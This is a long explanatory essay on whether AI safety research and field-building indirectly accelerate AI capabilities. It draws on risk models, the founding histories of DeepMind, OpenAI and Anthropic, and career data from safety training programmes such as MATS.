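# Does AI safety work speed up AI indirectly, and can anyone take account of it?

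## What does it mean for safety work to speed up AI indirectly?

AI safety is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. People in it do technical research, recruit researchers, found organisations, give grants and explain the subject to outsiders. Some of them worry that this work may bring more capable AI sooner. In the simplest case, a technique that makes a system safer also makes it better at its job. In other cases, the speed-up comes years later, when somebody else uses ideas or training from the safety field. Researchers and funders disagree about how large these later effects are and whether anyone can sensibly take account of them when choosing what to work on.

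### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in given conditions. It defines safety separately, as being unlikely to cause harm through malicious use or malfunction. In arguments about acceleration, "capabilities" nearly always means general ones, such as reasoning, planning and coding, that carry over from task to task. The end point most people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Estimates of how long AGI will take to arrive are called timelines, so speeding up AI means shortening timelines.

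*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a field ranging from speculative theory about advanced systems to technical work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research aims to help models withstand attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring research aims to detect hazards such as hidden functions inside a model. Alignment research tries to remove hazards from the model itself, such as dishonesty or power-seeking. Systemic safety addresses risks from the model's surroundings, including malicious uses of AI.

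Some of this work is fundamental research, which seeks a general understanding of learning systems without aiming at a particular product. The usual example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives the outputs it does. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, enlarges or strengthens the field through training programmes, university groups, conferences, grants and introductory writing.

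The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a safety researcher publishes a trick that speeds up training, and an engineer at a company would have found it four months later, the counterfactual effect is four extra months of using the trick. Replacement is the share of an effect that others would soon have produced anyway.

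### Direct and indirect effects

In one year, a small safety group might develop a training method to make a chatbot more truthful, run an eight-week introductory course, and publish a paper on the internals of neural networks.

The training method may directly affect capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Better accuracy is a gain in general capability. If the group's method works mainly by raising accuracy, the model's scores on standard benchmarks will rise along with its truthfulness score. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. To check for it, they propose that researchers measure a method's effect on both its safety target and some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. If the method improves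 the first and leaves the second roughly unchanged, it has improved the balance between safety and capabilities. The group can run this check before it publishes.

No such check exists for the course. One of its graduates might found an AI company five years later, and the company might train one of the most capable models of its day. Or an engineer elsewhere might read the paper on network internals, notice that one component does redundant work, and design an architecture that trains faster without it. Both would be indirect acceleration, because neither the course nor the paper improved any model when it came out, and the speed-up would depend on other people's later choices.

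The distinction concerns only the path of the effect, so a direct externality can be trivial and an indirect one can be larger than everything else the group ever does. Replacement matters for both, but it is much harder to judge for indirect ones. One would have to know whether the graduate would have founded a company without the course, and whether that company built anything its competitors would not have built in the same year.

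Safety work can speed up AI indirectly in at least five ways. People who enter AI through a safety course or grant may later take jobs building more capable systems. Organisations founded with safety in mind, and their funding, may end up at the front of AI development. Warnings about powerful AI draw attention to it, and some people who hear them will decide to invest in it or build it. Technical insights spread to people who had no part in producing them, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes is true of primary research in general. Safety work can also make AI products safer, which makes them easier to sell.

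The last route is the one that safety advocates are happiest to point out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) limits its scope to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It also describes worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and it presents progress on these worries as an enabler of innovation. This gives governments a reason to fund safety research, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, since wider adoption brings in revenue that pays for larger models.

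### Whether earlier AI is worse

Speeding up AI indirectly matters mainly if faster AI is harmful. The main argument that it is harmful is that it leaves less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, AI systems spend less time at each capability level, so researchers have less time to study systems at that level before the next ones arrive. This lowers expected safety progress at every level. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), rapid progress could also push decision-makers into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, although it could instead prompt useful reforms.

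The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. Later writers widened the idea from technology to progress of all kinds, as the EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied it to AI. In their version, quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, progress on the problems of AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability. Work that advances capabilities a little can still meet this standard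 if it advances safety much more.

The same 2002 essay contains the main counter-argument. Bostrom wrote that getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help reduce other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, weighed these two considerations in a conversation with the funder Open Philanthropy, recorded in *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). He accepted that faster progress may leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but thought that other considerations offset this, including the use of AI against other existential risks. He was "highly uncertain" of the overall effect. He thought that a funder concerned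 about safety would probably reduce risk if it began to fund AI work, even work that might hasten very advanced AI, because its involvement might push the field in a more safety-oriented direction. He also favoured bringing more talented researchers into the field because this would help projects of every kind, including those that reduce risk. The notes give no numbers for these conclusions.

A few months later, the same funder, GiveWell, attempted a numerical estimate in *Differential technological development* (2015). It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.165 points a year. GiveWell assumed that safely developed AI would make these other risks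 negligible, so getting it a year sooner would avoid about 0.165 points of risk. In this model, speeding up AI by a year therefore lowers total risk if the lost year of preparation adds less than 0.165 points to the risk from AI itself.

In the post's one illustration, if 20 more years of research would cut the AI risk in half, from 5 points to 2.5, each lost year adds 0.125 points of risk on average, and acceleration does slightly more good than harm. Raising the initial AI risk to 7 points, with everything else unchanged, is enough to make acceleration harmful on net, because each lost year then adds 0.175 points. Brian Tomasik, in a comment under the post, thought the risk from AI was close to ten times all the others combined. At that ratio, a rise of about an eighth of one per cent in the AI risk cancels the benefit of a whole year of acceleration.

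GiveWell called the net effect unclear and listed many limits to the model, some of them serious. Other risks will not arrive evenly. If a dangerous form of nanotechnology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 does nothing to reduce the risk from nanotechnology. The 5-point estimate already assumes some arrival date and some amount of preparation. The model also leaves out the possibility that the pace of progress may affect which country or organisation gets there first. Its useful but fairly narrow result is that the case for acceleration in this model depends on the other risks being large compared with the risk from AI, and fails quickly for anyone who thinks AI is the main danger.

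More recent models deal in months, and the exposure they count is exposure to AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. The rate of catastrophe at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having systems of that level in use, which accrues with every month. The term k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge shrinks both.

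Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level with more knowledge, but people spend more months exposed to it. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the added knowledge easily outweighs the harm of the longer exposure. A year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, and at full speed one extra month of delay removes roughly 6% of the total hazard. With other inputs, delay can increase the total hazard. For example, if the danger from systems in use is the same at every level, and training new ones adds none, delay only prolongs the exposure.

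The baseline result depends heavily on one number, the rate at which safety knowledge builds up. Gan chose that rate to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how far a particular safety regime would reduce risk, and describes the whole calibration as an illustrative scenario. The baseline also treats a month of safety research as equally productive whatever AI systems exist at the time. An early delay would help less if researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones, a possibility GiveWell raised in 2015. Delay also postpones benefits, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out.

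So the dispute depends largely on how big the risk from AI is compared with other risks, and on how much an extra month would improve safety. Someone who thinks both are large has good reason to count acceleration as a harm. Christiano's uncertainty was reasonable for someone who did not think both were large.

Even then, a project that accelerates AI may be worth doing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom said that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would substantially reduce existential risk, even if acceleration were itself harmful. His reason was that the safety field was much smaller. If, hypothetically, 50 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, the newcomers would triple the first group and enlarge the second by 1%. The argument weakens as the safety field grows, and it depends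 on how many recruits join each field.

### The argument for leaving indirect effects out

Some safety researchers accept that indirect acceleration happens and still deny that it should influence what anyone works on. Their argument has two premises.

1. Nobody can estimate the indirect effects of a given research project on capabilities.
2. Effects that nobody can estimate should not steer the choice between projects.

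If both hold, the imaginary safety group should check its training method for direct externalities and ignore what graduates of its course or readers of its paper might one day do.

The first premise is about how far a project moves timelines, not whether moving them does harm, which is what Christiano doubted. A funder with excellent records of where course graduates end up could still share that doubt, and another could be sure that earlier AI is worse but have no idea how the course affects timelines.

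The argument also needs both premises to be true under the same meaning of "estimate". If an estimate is a precise figure, the first premise is easy to accept, but the second looks weak because people routinely make decisions using rough ranges. If an estimate is any basis for thinking one project more likely than another to accelerate AI, the second premise becomes more plausible, but the first becomes much harder to defend.

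## Did the AI safety movement help create the leading AI companies?

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that in his opinion Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and one of Altman's harshest critics, had warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable discussion, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

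If Altman is right, the best example of indirect acceleration is the history of the AI industry. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the safety movement, goes further, writing in Astral Codex Ten that safety proponents started the best AI companies for safety reasons. The movement is a loose network of people influenced by Yudkowsky's online writing, who often call themselves rationalists; effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good; and donors close to both groups.

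Altman's remark is weak evidence on its own. He was answering a critic, and he had first-hand knowledge of only one of the two foundings he mentioned. We can check who took part in each founding against other accounts, but it is harder to judge whether it would have happened without those people.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million), making him DeepMind's first major investor. Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky all spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, as the list in *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos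 now up* (2010) confirms. The title of Hassabis's talk included the phrase "a new approach to AGI".

So Altman was right about the funding, but the movement does not seem to have supplied the idea. Legg told TIME that he settled on his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a PhD in AI in 2003, and he met Hassabis at University College London in 2009. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*, but he shared the belief that AGI would be safest if a single careful team built it.

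The founders therefore had their aim before they had Thiel's money. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and had planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess, so he would probably have looked for another way to reach Thiel. If that had failed, he would have struggled to raise money, because few people were interested in AI in 2010. Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet.

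By late 2012 the situation had changed so much that Baidu and Google bid up to $44 million to hire the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might have started about two years later, or its founders might have gone to work for a larger company. This is a guess, but the dates make a much longer delay unlikely.

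Delaying DeepMind by two years would not have delayed AI as a whole by two years. In 2016 the company's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade earlier than most researchers had expected. But DeepMind underestimated how much language models improve with size, and it fell behind for a while around 2019.

Fear of AI also helped fund DeepMind after the first round. Elon Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. He later boasted about the investment to Larry Page of Google, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company for $650 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, played a smaller part. He says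 his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### OpenAI

Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost it to Google. In July 2015, at his birthday party, he quarrelled with Page about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI by the end of the year. Musk also hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board in August 2015. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was angry with Musk and Reid Hoffman, who later joined OpenAI's board, for listening to DeepMind's plans and then helping to start a competitor.

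The safety movement is linked to OpenAI's founding more by its ideas than by its people. Metz and colleagues mention one researcher with ties to effective altruism who was present at the founding, Dario Amodei, and attribute no role to Yudkowsky. The evidence that Yudkowsky mattered is Altman's own statement, which deserves more weight here than it does for DeepMind because Altman co-founded OpenAI.

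Musk had other motives, including anger at losing DeepMind, but his quarrel with Page was about the danger that Yudkowsky had been publicising, and he wanted to counter a company that Yudkowsky had helped to fund. It is hard to see why Musk would have started an AI laboratory in 2015 without both that fear and that company. He could, however, have picked up the fear from someone outside the movement, and Hassabis had already given him a version of it over lunch. OpenAI's founding therefore seems to have depended heavily on worries about safety, but there is less reason to think it depended on any one person in the movement.

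It is also unclear what the founders thought a second laboratory would do for safety. Alexander admits he has not fully worked this out, since OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. A LessWrong reviewer of his book is not convinced, because much of its evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started one for reasons unrelated to competition from China. The founding may be the largest single case of acceleration in this history, unless a race was coming anyway, in which case OpenAI mostly changed who took part.

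### Anthropic

Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He was unhappy about OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which brought in $1 billion, because he thought it was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic, planning to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favoured.

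The early money came largely from the same circles. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds much of the movement's grantmaking, invested in the first round. A later round raised $580 million, and Fortune (2023) reports that Alameda Research Ventures led it. Alameda belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist whose exchange, FTX, later collapsed in a fraud. According to Tallinn, Bankman-Fried's side bought about $500 million of shares without voting rights, when the company was already making good progress.

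Of the three companies, Anthropic clearly has the closest ties to the movement. But its founders were already building some of the world's most capable models at OpenAI and would presumably have kept doing so somewhere, so the effect of founding Anthropic was to add another competitor.

Anthropic may have sped up AI development before it sold anything. By late 2022 it had built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had not released it. Mallaby writes that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot first. He argues that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, companies had little reason left to move gradually.

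The estimated speed-up also depends on whether we consider OpenAI alone or the whole safety movement. Anthropic already had a chatbot that could have taken ChatGPT's place, so OpenAI by itself may have brought such products forward by only a few months. But the safety movement helped found both companies, so its overall effect on timelines depends on when Google or someone else would have released such a product without either company.

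### The charge of "moderate accelerationism"

In 2025 a long essay on LessWrong described Anthropic's early researchers as "moderate accelerationists", citing mainly their work before Anthropic existed. Amodei and several other future founders had scaled up OpenAI's GPT models, using about 100 times more data and 10,000 times more computing power within three years. They had also published the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power, and from which competitors learned where to look. The writer thinks this work and the later decision to start a competing company each shortened timelines so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it.

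The essay considers what would have happened without OpenAI, which many versions of this charge do not. Its writer argues that nobody else was ready to train language models on text at OpenAI's scale. Google had invented the underlying architecture, but its head of AI research could not persuade executives to invest much more in language models even after GPT-3 came out. Microsoft might not have put $1 billion into OpenAI without GPT-2, and without that money OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3. The writer guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

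Google's hesitation is good evidence that GPT-3 came early, though the "few years" remain a guess. Metz and colleagues note that researchers at Google and other companies also saw these models as a possible path to AGI, so OpenAI was unusual only in how much it spent on them. The argument also shows more about Amodei's group than about the movement. Its members were talented machine-learning researchers who cared about safety, and some might have scaled language models just as fast even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky.

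In reply to the essay, someone who had worked at Anthropic since 2021 said that many of its factual claims were wrong and that they would have quit long ago if they agreed with it, but they gave little detail and relied partly on information that is not public. Another commenter conceded that GPT-3 had clearly shortened timelines with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought its early release was a good thing. They argued that if nobody had scaled up language models until later, better chips would have made progress much faster once it began, and that the earlier start gave people more time to study weaker systems.

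The essay's writer answered that the race after ChatGPT had also increased spending on chips, so the hardware would not have been equally advanced in both cases. The commenter agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still expected an earlier start to mean slower progress later. The writer admitted not knowing how to model the effect. The disagreement matters because if speeding up the start by a few years also slowed the later stages, safety work could lose much less than a few years.

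The same commenter argued that if everyone worried about the risks refuses to work on capable systems, progress slows a little, but the people left building them care less about safety. Alexander had asked his readers a similar question, using invented dates, about whether they would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. He added that the real gap might be 30 years, which could be long enough to transform safety research.

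Tallinn replied that he thinks Anthropic's founders would have raised the same money without his investment, perhaps at a better valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding investors. He believes venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, but that the founders did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He thinks investors known to care about safety may have helped with the first hires, but he is unsure.

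Tallinn has a stake in the answer, both as a shareholder and as someone defending a past decision, but the claim is believable. Microsoft's 2019 investment shows that a large company would pay for this kind of research before the boom. The $6 billion that Amazon and Google promised Anthropic in 2023 is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had changed the market by then. The movement's money was therefore probably easier to replace than its influence on what the founders wanted and who joined them.

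Tallinn also defended his general policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, arguing that his shares gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs donations. He granted that the criticism is fair if one asks what policy all like-minded investors should follow, rather than what his own money changed. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought raised the risk, or acquire a financial interest that might bias his judgement.

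### The Lightcone offices and Mechanize

Some people who had spent years building the movement came to suspect that they had made things worse. In August 2021 Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes. By its own estimate, 500 to 600 people used the space, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace told users that the office would close in March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes the messages in which they explained why.

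Habryka wrote that the movement's ideas and communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He thought the effect on timelines had been large. In his experience, learning about the risks of AGI had mostly made people more excited about building it. He also noted that people worried about AGI were responsible for much of the progress towards it, and took this as a sign that the worry itself had an effect. Another explanation is that the movement attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would be good at AI research anyway, but he thought this somewhat less likely.

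Habryka gave no strong reason for ranking the two explanations that way, though much depends on the ranking. Legg's case fits the second explanation better, because he had settled on AGI after reading Kurzweil.

Acceleration was only one reason for the closure. Habryka had lost trust in the wider community, especially after the collapse of FTX, and no longer wanted to help it grow indiscriminately. Pace complained of careerism and of how hard it was to shape a culture by providing desks. The decision shows that two well-informed people took the possible harm seriously enough to give up a popular project, but they had no measurements that others lacked. One reader asked what the founding of OpenAI more than seven years earlier had to do with an office in 2023. Lightcone went on to run another physical space, Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mainly hosts events and charges for most things.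 It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, while the old office had more than 100 regular members.

Two years later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, which nobody presented as a safety project. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they said the company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI agents could learn to do any job. They put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total paid to workers worldwide, and wanted to fully automate labour as soon as possible. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists Epoch among safety organisations in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

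The reaction was bitter. Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Tamay Besiroglu "a traitor". Mechanize is clearly an example of people moving from safety-related research into capabilities, but it is less clear how much it accelerates AI. Its first backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and a market that large would attract other founders. Still, Epoch probably gave the three founders detailed knowledge of what AI agents could not yet do, which is useful to a company that sells training for them. There is better data on how often graduates of safety training programmes make a similar move.

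### Counting benefits as broadly as costs

Bergal argues in her post that far more people should work on field-building. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In an appendix, she accepts that such work can do harm, for example by empowering people who make the field worse. Her best guess is still that the movement's work has been very positive overall, even after accounting for Bankman-Fried.

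In March 2026 a commenter challenged this, writing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of capacity-building. The commenter was not sure that these foundings should count, but wrote that if they do, the work has probably been "strongly net negative to date".

Habryka, who had closed an office partly over the same worry, replied that this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who defines the movement's effects broadly enough to include three companies must define its benefits just as broadly. Those include a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and a place among the few communities that people turn to when they try to understand AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

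Suppose, using invented numbers, that the foundings did 10 units of harm, the movement's effect on public understanding did 12 units of good, and its traceable grants and courses did 1 unit of good. Counting everything gives a total of +3, but counting the foundings and only the traceable benefits gives −9. The total can still be negative under the rule. If the effect on public understanding were worth 8 units, counting everything would give −1.

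Anyone who discounts the movement's role in founding these companies because others would have built similar ones should also ask whether others would have raised the alarm about AI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, had long dismissed Legg's forecast. TIME reports that in 2023 both suddenly came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, and were very worried about it. If the new systems persuaded them more than the movement's writing did, some of today's concern would have arisen without the movement, though later.

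Bergal agreed with Habryka. She also thought that a world without the acceleration would have faced the same risks more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully.

Her argument is convincing if the alternative was no movement at all, because a few extra years before ChatGPT would have done little for safety with hardly anyone working on it. It is less convincing if the alternative was a movement that wrote the same books and trained the same researchers but did not introduce founders to investors or start companies. That movement would have kept most of the benefits on Habryka's list and could have used the extra years to work on safety. Some of the harm would have remained, because writing about the dangers of AGI also led some readers to want to build it.

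Habryka thinks some kinds of field-building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad, and Bergal recommends looking at individual projects and the particular people they affect. She also expects future acceleration to be much smaller than any in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from people with no connection to the movement. An introduction that led to £1.4 million could make a real difference to an AGI company in 2010, when Hassabis had few other investors to ask, but would make little difference today.

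## Do training programmes send people into capabilities work?

Few people who come through the safety field become founders. Most take ordinary jobs, and some training programmes record which ones, so careers are the only indirect route with actual counts.

Some of the fullest records come from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced ones and ran its first round in the winter of 2021–22. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the winter 2023–24 round. Mentors set their own selection questions, and 63 of 429 applicants were admitted. Most went to Berkeley, where they did research under a mentor, wrote a research plan and presented their results. Many then applied to continue their projects in Berkeley or London. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 people and was offering a 12-week summer round with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

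### The charge and the answer

Critics worry that AI safety training programmes bring talented people into machine learning who would otherwise have stayed out, and then lose some of them to companies that build more capable systems. MATS, one such programme, responded to this worry in May 2023 in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*.

It argued that most scholars were already headed for careers in AI. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. It also argued that its selection favoured people who cared about safety, because it advertised mainly through safety channels, asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, and paid much less than the median scholar could have earned as an industry intern.

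MATS thought that adding one median scholar to safety work would offset adding 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy problems left. On that estimate, even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which MATS considered very unlikely, the other scholars would do far more good than those few did harm.

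The first two arguments weaken each other. If scholars were headed for jobs in AI companies, MATS deserves a lot of credit for each one who ends up in safety. If they were already committed to safety, few of them will move into capabilities, but many would have found safety work without MATS. Each argument could be true of some scholars, but MATS cannot fully rely on both for the same person.

### Where the alumni went

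In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

Two more alumni who chose "capabilities" replied too late for the main figures. Including them gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS considers that figure misleading because it excludes other late replies. A bigger problem is that about 84 alumni had not replied, and someone who has left to build language models has less reason to fill in a survey about alignment careers. If ten of the 84 had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 7%.

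A much less favourable figure came in March 2026, when someone from MATS commented under Bergal's post on field-building that the programme's career data showed an 8:1 ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs. These data follow people over time. At the start of the year, MATS had said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Together, the two figures imply that about 10% of alumni, or roughly 45 people, work on capabilities, although MATS may have used different definitions for each. The difference from the 2024 survey could come from alumni who did not reply to it, later job changes, or a stricter view of what counts as safety.

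MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. Its analysis gives no figure for capabilities work. Alumni most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30) and giving them professional connections (24). All of these would also help someone get a job building more capable models.

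Data from other programmes are thinner. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* One, LASR Labs, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes the claim only in recruitment posts. The largest collection of alumni careers Thomas-Walters found, compiled by Chris Clay, covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. He made the estimate quickly, partly by eye, and regards his results as a rough guide.

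Probably between 4% and 10% of trainees go into capabilities work. The higher figure comes from the programme that has followed its alumni most closely.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that one extra safety researcher offsets the harm done by w extra capabilities researchers. A programme that adds s people to safety and c people to capabilities does net harm only if

w × s < c, or w < c/s

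At 8:1, this means w must be below 1/8, so one capabilities researcher would have to do more harm than eight safety researchers could offset. If w is 5, MATS's lower value, a group of 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers does far more good than harm, because the 80 offset 400 capabilities researchers. The person who reported the 8:1 ratio thought w was probably closer to 100, though 10 would not be crazy.

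These values are guesses, but w can be estimated from the sizes of the two fields. If the risk depends on the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers, w equals the size of the capabilities field divided by the size of the safety field. Rocket and colleagues put the safety field at about 500 technical researchers in 2024. A w of 10 would then correspond to 5,000 capabilities researchers, and a w of 100 to 50,000. As in Bostrom's 2015 argument, the advantage shrinks as the safety field grows.

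MATS also uses the *median* capabilities researcher as its comparison, but its alumni are unlikely to be median. In the winter 2023–24 round, 40% of accepted scholars had perfect scores on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. An alumnus who joins the team training a leading company's next model also contributes more directly to capabilities than someone working on image generation. If that person advances capabilities as much as ten median researchers would, the range of 5 to 10 falls to between 0.5 and 1. This is still well above 1/8, but it leaves much less room for the other corrections.

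### What the alumni would have done otherwise

The 8:1 ratio describes the jobs alumni have. The programme's effect depends on how these differ from the jobs they would have had without it, so the same ratio could occur whether the programme moved people into capabilities work or away from it.

Suppose a programme has 90 alumni, of whom 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If, without the programme, 60 would have worked in safety, 25 in capabilities and 5 elsewhere, it has added 20 people to safety and removed 15 from capabilities. But if 78 would have worked in safety anyway, 2 in capabilities and 10 in physics, it has added 2 people to safety and 8 to capabilities, and it does net harm unless w is at least 4.

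There is some evidence for each story. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without the programme, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. One scholar thought they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but doubted this was realistic. But 24% said they would have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. These answers cover only one winter, and someone who spends it at a technology company may still work in safety later.

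Not everyone in the field was originally headed for AI. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he was fairly sure he would go into finance, and he came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A student group, a careers call and a year of internships helped change his mind. Nanda works on safety, but if someone with a similar history moved to capabilities, all of their capabilities work would count against field-building.

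BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, found that 123 graduates of its 2022 alignment course were working roughly full-time on safety by 2024, up from 18 when the course began. It judged from their survey answers and earlier career plans that 20 of the 105 newcomers, about a fifth, would not have been in safety without the course.

If the same fraction applied to MATS, only 16 of the 80 safety jobs would be due to the programme. If all 10 capabilities jobs were due to it, which is a harsh assumption, the break-even value of w would rise from 0.125 to about 0.6. MATS's own range of 5 to 10 is well above this, but a value in the adjusted range of 0.5 to 1 might fall below it.

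Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving has broader evidence that field-building changes careers. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them, without offering a list, to name the four most important influences on their careers. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Only 2% named MATS, which was still young.

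Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. She also notes that the answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. The survey is further limited as evidence about acceleration because the team chose people whose work it considered valuable or promising. A student group that sent half its members to build larger models could look excellent in such a survey, since few of those members would be in the sample. The results are decent evidence that these programmes can redirect people, but not of how many go in each direction.

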